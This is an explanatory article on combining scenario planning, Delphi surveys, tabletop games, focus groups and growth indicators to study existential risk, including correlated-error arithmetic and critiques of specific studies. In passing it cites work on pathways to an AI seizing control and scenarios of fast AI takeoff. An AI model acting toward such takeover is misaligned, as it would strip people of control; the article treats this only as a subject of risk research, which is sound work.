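# Combining scenario planning, Delphi surveys, games and growth indicators to study existential risk

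## What triangulation is and why rare catastrophes call for it

Existential risk studies is research into how humanity could die out, or lose its future for good, and what might prevent it. The field began in philosophy and has since spread into public health, engineering and the natural and social sciences. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), the first systematic bibliometric analysis of the field's literature, reports that this literature has grown considerably over the past two decades. Researchers in the field can't check a claim against past cases or run a test, as they could in most sciences, because an existential catastrophe has never happened and nobody can stage one.

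So researchers combine several methods. They write scenarios, survey experts, run games and focus groups, and project economic and social data into the future. Each method is weak on its own, but researchers hope that methods with different weaknesses can together support a conclusion that none could support alone. Social scientists call this strategy triangulation. They also complain, with reason, that authors use the word for studies that do something else.

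### The terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025) takes this definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Extinction of the human species* and notes that it also covers collapses short of extinction if humanity never recovers.

Global catastrophic risk is a looser term for the risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity recovers. Definitions differ on how much harm counts. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one proposal that sets the threshold at 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, and another, from the Global Challenges Foundation, that sets it at 10% of the world's population, or a little over 800 million people. *Prioritizing risks from AI*, a survey of 272 AI experts, counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than 1 million deaths or 100 billion dollars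 in losses. The highest of these death thresholds is some 800 times the lowest. An expert could call a catastrophe "probable" under one threshold and "very unlikely" under another without changing her mind, so an estimate of its probability means little unless the threshold is known.

A pathway is a sequence of events and conditions that leads from the present to a catastrophe. ÓhÉigeartaigh describes one that biosecurity researchers call "wildfire": one or more pandemic agents spread, the supply of food, water and power falters, law enforcement fails, and civilisation collapses. The pathway starts with a hazard, pandemics, and sets out the steps by which it could cause a catastrophe, so a reader can ask whether each step would lead to the next.

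Cascading risks are connected risks that amplify one another, so their joint damage exceeds the sum of their separate damages. If a drought alone would cut world output by 5% and a war alone by 10%, the two cascade when together they cut it by, say, 25%. Undheim and Ahmad (2024), in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks in AI, climate, synthetic bio, and financial markets by 2075*, include contagion in their definition, where damage spreads into related systems, as when volcanic ash from Iceland disrupted transport and supply chains in 2010. Cascades matter to this field because "merely" catastrophic risks could combine to endanger the foundations of society, as Undheim (2023) argues in *The Emergence of a Cascading X-Risks Paradigm Steeped in Transdisciplinarity*. ÓhÉigeartaigh similarly thinks nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly but likely to cripple the world's response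 to other threats.

### Why the usual evidence fails

Insurers estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past house fires. A similar approach works for a few natural hazards that threaten the whole planet. Astronomers have traced the paths of 95% of asteroids more than a kilometre across, and ÓhÉigeartaigh reports an estimate of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by one of that size in the coming century. He also reviews work by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues, who used the long survival of the genus *Homo* to put the yearly chance of extinction from all natural causes below 1 in 870,000. Even that figure may be too reassuring, because modern civilisation depends on fragile systems that early humans did not need.

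Nothing comparable exists for human-made dangers. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years without causing human extinction. Suppose each year carried the same independent chance *p* of their doing so. The probability of 81 years without extinction would then be (1 − *p*)^81. If *p* were 1%, this would be 44%, so the record would be unsurprising, yet a 1% yearly risk compounds to a 63% chance of extinction within a century. The record becomes improbable at the conventional 5% level only when *p* exceeds about 3.6%. Engineered pathogens and advanced AI have shorter records, which rule out even less.

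Survival is weaker evidence than this calculation suggests, because nobody is around to record an extinction. Anyone who checks the record will find that their own species has survived, whether the risk was low or the species was lucky. Suppose the yearly extinction risk is either 1% or one in a million. In both cases, an observer who exists to check is certain to find no past extinction of her own species. Because this observation is equally likely under both hypotheses, it cannot favour either. Philosophers dispute how widely this argument applies, but it is certainly weaker for catastrophes that leave survivors. Historians can estimate, for example, that the 1918 influenza killed 1% to 5% of the world's population.

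Experiments fail too, because researchers cannot start a nuclear war to see whether smoke from burning cities blocks the sun. They can study separate links of a pathway, such as how soot rises and spreads, and join them in a model, but the result then depends on the model's assumptions. One modelling team that ÓhÉigeartaigh compares estimates that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people through famine, while another predicts less soot and milder effects from nuclear exchanges. Expert judgements differ as widely, and there is no outcome to check them against. On engineered pathogens, Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the likelihood of full human extinction "extremely low", while the philosopher Toby Ord puts the risk for the coming century as high as 1 in 30.

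### From psychological tests to triangulation

Surveyors locate a distant tower by sighting it from two known points, because a single bearing shows only the line on which the tower lies. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) gave psychologists a statistical version of this idea. Scores on an anxiety questionnaire reflect both anxiety and the effects of the questionnaire itself, such as some people's habit of agreeing with every item. Campbell and Fiske therefore treated validation as typically convergent, meaning that a second, independent procedure has to confirm the first.

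Their matrix, which Lancaster University describes in *Multitrait-multimethod matrix*, measures each of at least two distinct traits by at least two methods. Suppose pupils and their teachers both rate the pupils' anxiety and sociability. If the two ratings of anxiety correlate at 0.5, while the pupils' own ratings of anxiety and sociability correlate at only 0.1, the anxiety scores probably track anxiety. If the second correlation is 0.6, the scores depend more on the questionnaire than on the trait. Eugene Webb and colleagues extended the argument to social research in general in *Unobtrusive Measures* in 1966, and the sociologist Norman Denzin later widened triangulation to cover different data sources, investigators and theories as well as methods.

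A study of catastrophe seldom has enough cases to fill such a matrix with correlations. Even psychologists have trouble separating trait from method cleanly, which is one reason *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* recently revised the framework. The logic still applies, and it suggests studying at least two risks with at least two methods. If a panel of experts rates every risk as grave, the panel may simply be pessimistic. Pessimism would not explain the result if the panel ranked one pathway far above another and a model that other people built from other data gave the same order.

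Agreement between methods is weaker evidence if the methods could go wrong together. Suppose a researcher initially gives a claim about a pathway a 20% chance of being true, and each of three methods supports such a claim 70% of the time when it is true and 30% of the time when it is false. If the errors are independent, each supporting result multiplies the odds by 7/3, so three of them raise the odds from 1:4 to about 3.2:1, a probability of 76%. If all three methods draw on the same experts and always err together, the second and third results add nothing and the probability stops at 37%. Independence is therefore worth designing for. In *Triangulation in Evaluation*, Greene and McClintock (1985) classified studies by whether the methods were independent and whether they ran in sequence or at the same time.

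Sources usually depend partly on one another. *Hazards with escalation potential* (International Science Council, 2023) used a literature review, an expert survey and expert consultations to pick out 10 hazards, from a catalogue of 302, that could escalate into global catastrophe. Experts read the literature, and some of them write it, so agreement among these three sources would be weaker evidence than agreement among three independent ones.

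Triangulation also differs from complementarity, in which the methods answer different questions. *Toward a Conceptual Framework for Mixed-Method Evaluation Designs* (Greene, Caracelli and Graham, 1989) lists the two among five purposes for mixing methods, based on a review of the theory and 57 evaluations of educational and social programmes. In a complementary design, the results of one method enhance or clarify those of another (Global Family Research Project, *Advancing mixed method evaluation*). For example, a survey might find that experts fear engineered pathogens, and a game might show ministers quarrelling over border closures. Together the findings give a fuller picture, but neither confirms the other.

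Greene and colleagues found that evaluators often misused the term triangulation, claiming it as their purpose when their design could not achieve it. Relatively few of the evaluations integrated the different kinds of data in the analysis. Researchers can catch this mistake early by writing down the question the methods share and, for each method, a result that would contradict the others. If no possible outcome of the game would count against the survey's findings, combining the two is not triangulation.

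### The five methods in outline

In scenario planning, writers start with driving forces, such as the spread of a technology or a rise in temperature, and with what they know of history. From these they develop a small set of scenarios, which are coherent accounts of how the future could unfold. They present the scenarios as plausible, not as predictions.

For a Delphi survey the researcher needs a list of questions and a panel of experts, who answer anonymously in rounds, see the group's answers and reasons, and may revise their own. The product is a set of ratings or probabilities, together with whatever disagreement remains. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, for example, experts gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years if business went on as usual. (A modified Delphi departs from the classic form, for instance by starting from prepared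 items.)

A tabletop exercise starts with an opening situation, a set of rules and players in assigned roles, who decide how to act as the scenario unfolds. It produces a record of their decisions and the consequences in play. Academics have been refining one such game, Intelligence Rising, since 2019, and Axios (2025) reported in *Seeing the future of AI* that it validates the alarm about runaway competition between AI developers. "Validates" is too strong, because the players' choices are a kind of evidence, but the consequences come from the game's method for deciding what follows from each action.

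In a focus group, a moderator leads a handful of people in discussing a prompt, often a scenario. Researchers then search the transcript for reasons, objections and pathways that a questionnaire would have missed.

Growth indicators are quantities measured over time, such as world GDP or trade. The researcher combines past values with assumptions about how each scenario would change the trend to produce a set of projected curves. These projections can be no better than those assumptions.

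The methods share more inputs than this outline suggests. The same scenario can supply the survey's prompt, the game's opening and the model's shocks, in which case its omissions carry over to all three.

### The Stanford Cascading Risk Study

One project set out to use all five methods. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's page *Stanford Cascading Risk Study* lists Stephen Luby, a professor of medicine, as principal investigator and Trond Arne Undheim, a futurist and research fellow at the initiative, as the day-to-day contact. The project aims to better understand the risks of human extinction, especially the destructive trajectories that researchers miss when they study each risk separately. The initiative opened the survey to experts, students, executives and activists.

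In the abstract of *Scenarios 2075*, Undheim (2023) names eight methods and describes the study as triangulating between them. The table compares his list with what had appeared by October 2026.

| Method in the 2023 abstract | What has appeared |
|---|---|
| Scenario planning | Five scenarios set in 2075, as texts and videos |
| Modified Delphi survey | First findings from 145 experts |
| Quantitative growth indicators | A model with 19 indicators |
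| Literature review | Supporting material in the papers |
| Taxonomy development | A short sketch in the indicator paper |
| Board game creation | A description of a game, no results |
| Focus groups and interviews | An invitation to take part, no results |
| Case study research | Nothing found |

The published parts fit complementarity better than triangulation because they address different questions. The survey asked experts how they perceive the risks, while Undheim and Ahmad used their model to ask how many simultaneous hazards would put the world on a path towards extinction. The parts also share a source, because the survey included summaries of the same five scenarios that Undheim and Ahmad turned into numbers. Undheim writes that the survey confirms the relevance of the five factors behind the scenarios, but the respondents had those scenarios in front of them.

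The focus groups exist only as a plan. On its page, the initiative asked survey respondents whether they would join a three-hour session, online or in person at Stanford or near Boston, with a group discussion and a customised board game. Undheim described what is probably the same game in *Shall we play a game*, an undated interview on the Redefining Society and Technology Podcast. He said students and other players told him it made them feel they could act on real issues. The anecdote is about how the game felt, and he offered no findings about pathways.

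The initiative also announced a live exercise that was not in the 2023 list, the *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*. It sought 25 volunteers for seven hours of role play at Stanford's Emergency Operations Center, with each hour representing one day of a crisis. The call for volunteers gives a deadline of 1 August but no year, and there seems to be no public report that the exercise took place.

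The latest result found so far is the indicator model, which Undheim and Ahmad published in March 2024. No second survey round, focus-group analysis or game data has turned up since, although such results could exist unpublished or in an obscure source. According to IndustryWeek's biography *Trond Undheim*, he is a former research scholar at Stanford.

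## Choosing the methods and the order in which they run

A team should decide on its question before choosing its methods, because each method produces a different kind of result. A game produces a record of decisions, so it cannot provide an estimate of the probability of an engineered pandemic. A Delphi survey can provide that estimate, but it is a poor guide to what a health minister would do on the third day of an outbreak. The table lists five common questions, the method best suited to each, and a second method whose results could contradict those of the first.

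| Question | Main method | What it produces | Another method that could contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could happen? | Scenario planning | A small set of pathways | An open question to experts who have not read the scenarios |
| How likely is it? | Delphi survey | Probabilities, reasons and remaining disagreement | A model built from past accidents and near misses |
| How would governments and companies respond? | Tabletop exercise | Decisions made under pressure | Case studies of past crises |
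| What is missing from the study so far? | Focus group | Objections and overlooked pathways | A literature search by another team |
| How large would the damage be? | Growth indicators | Projected losses | An existing model of the climate, an epidemic or the economy |

A team that uses only the main methods gets one answer to each of five questions, so the methods complement each other. To triangulate, it needs at least two methods in the same row. A team that can use only two methods therefore has to choose between a first overview of the subject and more confidence in one claim.

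Some of these matches are looser than the table suggests. Forecasting methods have limitations, especially for unlikely, high-impact events, and *A gentle introduction to risk frameworks beyond forecasting* recommends using qualitative foresight alongside them. Damage is hardest to estimate for cascading risks. To model several entangled global systems with the usual quantitative tools, modellers need unrealistically precise values for a vast number of parameters, according to the Cascade Institute's *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 technical synopsis of results* (2025). For example, an epidemic model can give a usable range for deaths from influenza, but if the pandemic also halts food trade and brings down banks, the estimate depends on links between those systems that nobody has measured.

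The wording of the question needs as much care as the choice of method. "Could a pandemic end civilisation?" leaves each team to choose its own threshold and deadline. If the survey asks about 2100 and the modeller stops at 2050, their results can differ without either being wrong. A usable version might be "What is the probability that an engineered pathogen kills at least 10% of the world's population before 2075, if governments keep their present precautions?"

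### How Beard, Rowe and Fox rate the methods

For the question "how likely is it?", researchers have a systematic comparison to draw on. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, reviewed 67 published claims about 13 kinds of hazard. They then rated the available methods, from Very Low to High, on four criteria:

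- Rigour is how well a method uses the limited evidence, including evidence from different fields.
- Uncertainty is how well it handles and expresses doubt, and whether it helps to overcome bias.
- Accessibility is whether a small, interdisciplinary group could carry it out.
- Usefulness, which they call utility, is whether the results are credible and help people to set policy.

A question mark in the table shows that they were less sure of the rating.

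| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments, such as inferring humanity's future from our place in history | Very Low | Very Low | High | Very Low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium? | Medium? |
| Bayesian networks | High/Medium | High | Low | Medium? |
| Adapted large-scale models | High | High | Very Low | High |
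| One person's judgement | Low/Medium | Very Low | High | Low |
| Simple expert surveys | Medium | Low | Medium? | Low |
| Surveys that give some experts more weight | Low/Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Delphi and other enhanced elicitation | High/Medium | Medium? | Low | Medium? |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium? | Low |

(A fault tree is a diagram that traces a disaster back to the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it. A Bayesian network extends the idea by letting the probability of each event depend on others.)

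The three strongest methods are Bayesian networks, adapted large-scale models and enhanced elicitation, but none is best on every criterion, and all three are hard for a small group to carry out. Beard and colleagues conclude that a method's fit with the researchers' purpose and resources matters more than its overall score.

They nevertheless want the field to use Delphi more. A Delphi panel can draw on several disciplines, and its members have to give reasons and can revise their first estimates when they learn something. The realistic alternative is often worse, since 45% of the sources in the review, including every source on AI, relied at least partly on somebody's opinion without direct reference to a model, data or an argument. If a study will rest on opinion anyway, a structured survey is better than a show of hands at a conference.

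Beard and colleagues also list ways a panel can go wrong: the organisers may choose experts who already agree, members may adjust their answers to fit in, and discussion can push people towards opposite extremes. When Beard and colleagues wrote, nobody had used Delphi to quantify existential risk. Researchers have since come closer with the survey of 272 AI experts described earlier, a three-round Delphi study reported in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

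The ratings are informal judgements, and there is no record of existential catastrophes to test the methods against. Their scope is also narrower than that of most combined studies. Beard and colleagues considered only ways of estimating likelihood, not severity, so games and focus groups do not appear. Projected growth indicators come closest to "extrapolation and toy models", which are easy to use but rated Low on everything else.

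How well researchers carry out a method can matter more than which one they choose. Beard and colleagues describe two teams that estimated the risk that influenza research starts a pandemic. Both teams used the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that biosecurity then fails. Their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

### In parallel or in sequence

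In a parallel design, the teams start from the same written question and compare results only at the end. In a sequential design, each method builds on the output of the one before it. For example, writers draft scenarios, experts rate them, and players act them out.

Running the methods in sequence saves work, since one set of scenarios can serve three methods and the survey can identify the pathways worth exploring in a game. It can also make a hard question answerable. Beard and colleagues describe an unpublished study in which David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural disease that kills a billion people. At first they disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim challenged them to name a fundamental reason why it couldn't, and had them think through what properties such a disease would need. They then gave useful answers and broadly agreed, though one still held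 that public health measures would always prevent such a pandemic.

Manheim might have learned little from a questionnaire alone. But the experts agreed after he had argued with them, so he partly caused their agreement. It helped that the specialists worked out the properties of the disease themselves, because if he had given them a finished story, their answers would have depended more on its details.

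The main drawback of running the methods in sequence is that later methods inherit the omissions and errors of earlier ones. Suppose each of three methods has an independent 60% chance of finding a given pathway. If the teams work in parallel, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4³, or 94%. If the survey panel and the players consider only what the scenario writers give them, the chance stays at 60%. Wrong numbers also carry over, so if the writers assume a drought twice as severe as the evidence supports, the game and the projections will start from that drought.

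The order therefore determines whose omissions carry over into the later methods. For the United Nations' Global Risk Report, the authors ran a survey before writing the scenarios. The UN's *Scenario methodology note* explains that each scenario features one main risk, and that the authors added others according to how closely the survey results connected them. This protects the scenarios from the writers' personal preoccupations but builds in the respondents' blind spots. Because the scenarios draw on the survey results, they cannot be cited as confirmation of them.

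Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel, who had evaluated methods for estimating existential risk in 2013, proposed showing a panel of experts the results of all the methods and then asking for an overall estimate. Beard and colleagues object that this would blend different perspectives, lose insight, introduce bias and add work. The objection is strong if the panel answers only once, but much weaker if the panellists give one estimate before seeing the other results and another afterwards. The team can then treat the first estimate as separate evidence and the second as the panel's summary of all the evidence.

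Most studies will do best to run methods in sequence where one needs another's output and in parallel where one is meant to check another. One team might write scenarios and turn them into a game, while a second runs a Delphi survey that starts with open-ended questions and a third builds projections from historical data. The game depends on the scenarios, but the survey and the projections can still contradict both.

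### How much correlated methods are worth

The errors of different methods are usually partly correlated. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) found that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. As *Why Are Experts Correlated?* recounts, they imagined a decision-maker who consults several equally correlated experts, and asked how many independent experts would leave her with the same error.

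The calculation is short. Suppose *n* methods estimate the same quantity. Each has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two methods have correlation ρ. The average of the estimates then has an error with variance

σ² × [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ] / *n*

For *k* independent methods the variance would be σ²/*k*. Setting the two equal and solving for *k* gives the effective number of methods:

effective number = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

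With five methods and a correlation of 0.6, the effective number is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more methods hardly helps, because for any positive correlation the effective number never exceeds 1/ρ, which here is about 1.7. Each method's error has a part that all the methods share, such as error from a scenario that exaggerates the danger, and a part of its own. The correlation is the fraction of the error variance that comes from the shared part. When the team averages more methods, their own errors tend to cancel, but the shared error stays. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) shows that the same ceiling applies to probabilities given by equally correlated experts.

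Correlation between methods can change a conclusion a lot. Suppose a claim has an initial probability of 1% (odds of 1:99), and each method's result is three times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. Five independent methods multiply the odds by 3⁵, or 243, which raises the probability to 71%. With a correlation of 0.6, the same five results multiply the odds by only 3¹·⁴⁷, or about 5, which raises the probability to about 5%. The table gives the values in between.

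| Correlation between errors | Effective number of methods, out of five | Probability of the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 71% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 18% |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 8% |
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 1 | 3% |

Two independent methods would raise the probability to 8%, whereas methods with a correlation of 0.6 could raise it to no more than 6%, however many were used. A small team using two largely independent methods can therefore learn more than a large team using five strongly correlated ones.

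These figures assume that the errors follow a normal distribution, that every pair of methods has the same correlation, that this correlation is the same whether or not the claim is true, and that all five methods give identical readings. The last assumption can be relaxed, since unequal readings lead to the same answer if their likelihood ratios have a geometric mean of 3. Normality matters more, because it allows the effective number to serve as the exponent. *Phantom Evidence* (2026) derives a similar result for the average case, showing that with normal errors the expected weight of evidence grows with the effective number of observations rather than the actual number.

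The formula does not apply exactly to methods that return a yes or no, but shared errors do similar harm there. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) considers 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they are independent, all 14 will be wrong together in about one in 20 million cases. In a simulation with a correlation of only 0.2 in the hidden variable behind their answers, they were all wrong in about one in 2,000 cases, which would look completely certain to anyone who saw only the verdicts.

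Nobody can measure the correlation for existential risk, because that would require a record of true outcomes. There is also no safe default, since *Why Are Experts Correlated?* notes that agreement between judges varies greatly between fields. A team can still calculate its conclusion for several correlations, as in the table, and report whether it holds at the higher ones. It can also list what the methods share, such as people, texts, data and assumptions, and remove what it can.

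The first step may be to use different people for each method. *Multiple Experts vs. Multiple Methods* compared averaging estimates from several experts with averaging estimates that one expert made using several methods. Both improved estimates, with diminishing returns, but adding experts generally helped much more. The experts were judging correlations rather than catastrophes, so the size of the advantage may not carry over. The reason for it probably does: a person who changes methods keeps the same knowledge and blind spots.

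### The Stanford study's shared scenarios

The Stanford study's scenarios were inputs to both its survey and its indicator model. Undheim and Ahmad explain in *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* how they turned the scenarios into numbers. They picked one or two key events in each scenario, matched the driving forces to the indicators, and bent the indicators' curves at the dates of the events.

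The researchers chose to include AI and synthetic biology in the scenarios, the survey and the model, so the apparent agreement among the three about this danger is not triangulation. Two of the five scenarios concern runaway AI and synthetic biology, and the researchers gave survey respondents a text about each. Undheim reports that the respondents had heightened concern about biotechnology and AI, and especially about the two together. The modellers examined only three combinations of scenarios in detail before combining all the disasters in one, and the first of the three paired AI with synthetic biology.

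The model depends only partly on the stories. Its starting trends come from 10 to 50 years of data from outside sources, and Undheim and Ahmad took the length of a typical slump from the Great Depression. But the disasters are assumptions, such as the drought in the climate scenario that destroys half the world's food production in 2055. The model can show what such a drought might do to trade under the chosen growth rates, but it provides no evidence that the drought will happen.

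One survey result deserves more weight than the others because it runs against the scenarios. Most of them describe a world that is dying, or close to it, by 2075, but Undheim reports that the 145 experts did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, although they were strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. Any influence from the scenarios should have made the experts fear an earlier date, so the scenarios are unlikely to explain this answer. The respondents may still share other biases.

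It would be wrong to apply the formula to the whole study with a correlation of 0.6, because nobody has measured that correlation and the survey and the model estimate different quantities. With a small change to the survey, the researchers could have run a better test, showing the scenarios to a random half of the respondents and asking the other half the same questions without them. If both halves worried equally about AI and biotechnology, the scenarios would be an unlikely cause of that worry. With about 72 people in each half, the two percentages would have to differ by roughly 16 points to stand out from chance, so the test would detect only a strong influence.

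The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative planned to use focus groups and a board game as well as a survey. The two additions would have provided little independent evidence, because all three methods would have relied on survey respondents who already had the scenarios in mind.

### What to fix before the study starts

The simplest safeguard is to use separate panels. Nobody who writes the scenarios should rate them, and survey respondents should not reappear as players if the game is meant to check the survey. Using different people is not enough, however, because many expert communities are so close-knit that even anonymous answers given remotely may not be independent, as Beard and colleagues point out. Experts who have read the same famous estimate will tend to repeat it, and *Combining Overlapping Information* analyses this kind of dependence through shared information. The organisers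 can recruit from different disciplines and countries, and ask panellists which published estimates they know. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, similarly concluded from the mathematics that one should either find ways to make experts relatively independent or allow for their dependence when combining their opinions.

The research teams should also be separate. If one person writes the survey, designs the game's rules and sets the model's growth rates, her view of the world shapes all three. A large project can give each task to different people and let one coordinator see everything. A small group without enough staff for this should keep two methods properly separate and describe the rest as complementary.

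Blind stages protect this separation during the work. Each team deposits a dated result before it sees anyone else's. A modeller who knows that the panel put the risk at 2% will be tempted to recheck his assumptions if he gets 20% and to leave them alone if he gets 3%. Teams that have to work in sequence can log who saw which material and when, so that readers can judge how independent each result was.

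Before any results come in, the team should also write down what will count as agreement, because otherwise almost any two findings can be made to look alike. Overlapping ranges are a poor test for probabilities, since a range as wide as 0.1% to 30% will overlap with nearly any other estimate. A stricter rule might require the two central estimates to be within a factor of three of each other and each range to span no more than a factor of ten.

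The team can calculate how often two rankings would match by chance. If two methods rank five pathways at random, they will agree on first place one time in five, on the top two in either order one time in ten, and on the whole order one time in 120. A shared first place is therefore weak evidence, and a team that intends to rely on it should say so in advance. The same document should state which results would count as a conflict and who will investigate it.

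## Writing the scenarios

Scenario writers have to reduce an unlimited number of possible futures to a handful. They first set the scope and time horizon, then list the driving forces, pick out the critical uncertainties, build a set of scenarios, check each one for contradictions, and write the narratives. GO-Science's *The Futures Toolkit* (2024), a British government guide for policymakers, gives instructions for most of these steps, including group sizes and timings.

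### From a question to the critical uncertainties

A team with a narrow scope misses causes just outside it. GO-Science gives the example of a team that studies the future of the car and misses changes in how people travel that a team studying mobility would notice. A team that asks only about laboratory leaks will overlook deliberate attacks. A better question would be "How could an engineered pathogen kill at least 10% of the world's population before 2075, and what might stop it?" To answer the second half, the writers must include futures in which the catastrophe doesn't happen.

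GO-Science recommends a horizon of at least five years, and generally 10 to 20 or more. Slow dangers such as warming need a longer horizon, but writers know less about a world further in the future. *Long range subjective probability*, a study of political forecasts 10 to 25 years ahead, aimed only for a modest proof of concept, because even people who are relatively optimistic about such forecasts have low expectations of them. A team that looks 50 years ahead should therefore add an earlier checkpoint, such as 2040, when readers can compare the scenarios with what has happened.

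The team also needs a cutoff date, after which it stops adding news. Without one, readers can't tell whether the writers rejected a development or hadn't heard of it. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, wrote and revised its AI scenarios between August 2024 and April 2025 as the technology changed, then declared April 2025 its cutoff.

Next the team lists driving forces, the trends and conditions that shape events. GO-Science suggests a two-hour workshop in which at least six people look for political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental forces. They should state each force as a change, such as "DNA synthesis gets cheaper", because a topic such as "biotechnology" is too vague.

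The participants then place each force on a chart by how important it is and how certain its outcome is. Cheaper DNA synthesis is important and fairly certain, so it belongs in the background of every scenario. The critical uncertainties are the important forces with uncertain outcomes, such as whether companies screen orders for dangerous DNA, or whether governments share samples during an outbreak. Participants can easily underrate a force because it has never caused a disaster, so the team should keep the forces it discards and show them to someone else later.

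### Three ways to build the set

| Approach | Starting point | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two axes | Two critical uncertainties | Four contrasting futures | Other uncertainties drop out |
| Morphological analysis | Several factors, each with a few possible states | Every consistent combination | Too many combinations to read |
| Working back | A stated catastrophe | Sequences of events that could cause it | Catastrophes that nobody named stay hidden |

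For the two-axis approach, GO-Science advises collecting at least ten critical uncertainties and describing each as a line between two opposite outcomes. A group of 8 to 12 people sorts the uncertainties into two clusters, turns each cluster into an axis, and crosses the axes to get four futures. The workshop takes four to five hours. In its Net Zero Society project, GO-Science used economic growth and technical progress as one axis, and social cohesion and trust in institutions as the other. Two of the four futures were called Atomised Society and Slow Lane Society.

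The two axes have to be independent, or some of the four futures will make no sense. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) uses whether AI systems are conscious and whether people believe they are. All four combinations are possible, and the paper ranks the future in which AI is conscious but people believe it isn't as the most dangerous. That ranking depends on the judgement that AI suffering could be severe and very widespread, but a reader who disagrees can still use the four futures.

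But most problems have more than two important uncertainties, and clustering can hide the differences between them. GO-Science put productivity growth and the quality of new housing on the same axis, so the chart can't separately show a future with high productivity and badly insulated homes. Ten uncertainties with two outcomes each allow 1,024 futures, and the chart shows four of them.

In morphological analysis, the writers list several factors, give each a few possible states, and form every combination. They then remove the contradictory combinations by checking the states in pairs, which is easier than checking each combination. Five factors with three states each give 243 combinations but only 90 pairs. If two states cannot occur together, the writers can delete all 27 combinations that contain both. They should then write up a few of the remaining combinations that differ greatly from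 one another.

In the third approach, backcasting, the writers start from a catastrophe and work back to the present, asking at each step what must have happened just before. GO-Science teaches backcasting for futures that people want. Participants build a timeline, mark the events that have to occur, and score how much control they have over each. The same steps work for a disaster, except that the purpose is to find events to prevent.

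*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) uses fault trees in this way. It starts from an AI far more intelligent than humans seizing control, and sets out the combinations of events and conditions that could lead to this, along with interventions that could prevent it. For the engineered pathogen, the catastrophe at the top of the tree would require that someone makes a dangerous pathogen, that it escapes or someone releases it, and that it spreads faster than governments respond. Preventing any one of these three would be enough to prevent the catastrophe. But the pathogen can get out through an accident or an attack, so a government has to prevent both to block the second step.

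Working backward from the outcome is the best of the three for finding places to intervene, but because the writers assume the outcome, they learn nothing about its probability. GO-Science has a quick exercise that could expose weak steps in a scenario. One group builds a timeline forward from today while another works backward from the catastrophe, and neither sees the other's work until both have finished. If the forward group never gets close to the catastrophe, the backward group has probably assumed a step it can't explain.

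### A morphological study of advanced AI

Morphological analysis can be applied to a large subject, but the numbers it produces can mislead. *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) uses it to divide the future of AI into 14 dimensions, such as the speed of progress, the kind of organisation that builds the first advanced system, and the strength of international governance. Each dimension has three or four possible conditions. The paper gives a total of 47 conditions, but its table lists 46, with four conditions for four of the dimensions and three for the other ten. That makes 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, combinations.

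A small group usually makes the judgements in a morphological study. Kilian and colleagues instead surveyed AI researchers, risk analysts and people from AI safety forums, because expertise was scarce and opinion divided. They received 79 surveys on how likely each condition was and 42 on its impact. Fewer people may have completed the impact survey because its questions were difficult, and many respondents found them speculative. A "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within days at most, received the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of 45. An arms race scored 86 for impact and 67 for likelihood.

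The researchers paired the conditions, removed inconsistent pairs, and averaged the two scores within each remaining pair. An algorithm then grouped the pairs with similar scores into four clusters, which the researchers developed into four futures:

- In Balancing Act, countries turn inward and AI progresses slowly. Advanced AI takes more than 40 years, and cyberattacks are the main danger.
- In Accelerating Change, technology giants compete in several countries, and society changes faster than its institutions can manage. Advanced AI arrives in 20 to 40 years.
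- In Shadow Intelligent Networks, advanced abilities emerge from networks of interacting AI systems, also in 20 to 40 years.
- In Emergence, a centralised programme outside the West makes a sudden leap during an arms race, within 20 years.

These futures differ in speed, in who holds power and in what goes wrong, so a later survey or game could use them to compare responses. They are less useful as estimates of probability. In one example, Kilian and colleagues give human-level AI a likelihood of 0.51, a competitive takeoff 0.55, and the two together 0.53. The chance that both happen cannot exceed the chance of the less likely one, which is 0.51, and it would be about 0.28 if the two were independent.

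The error grows with each added condition. If each condition independently had a 70% chance, a future with one condition from each of the 14 dimensions would have a probability of only 0.7%. Kilian and colleagues' description of Emergence as "somewhat unlikely" therefore applies to a typical condition in that scenario, not to all of its conditions occurring together.

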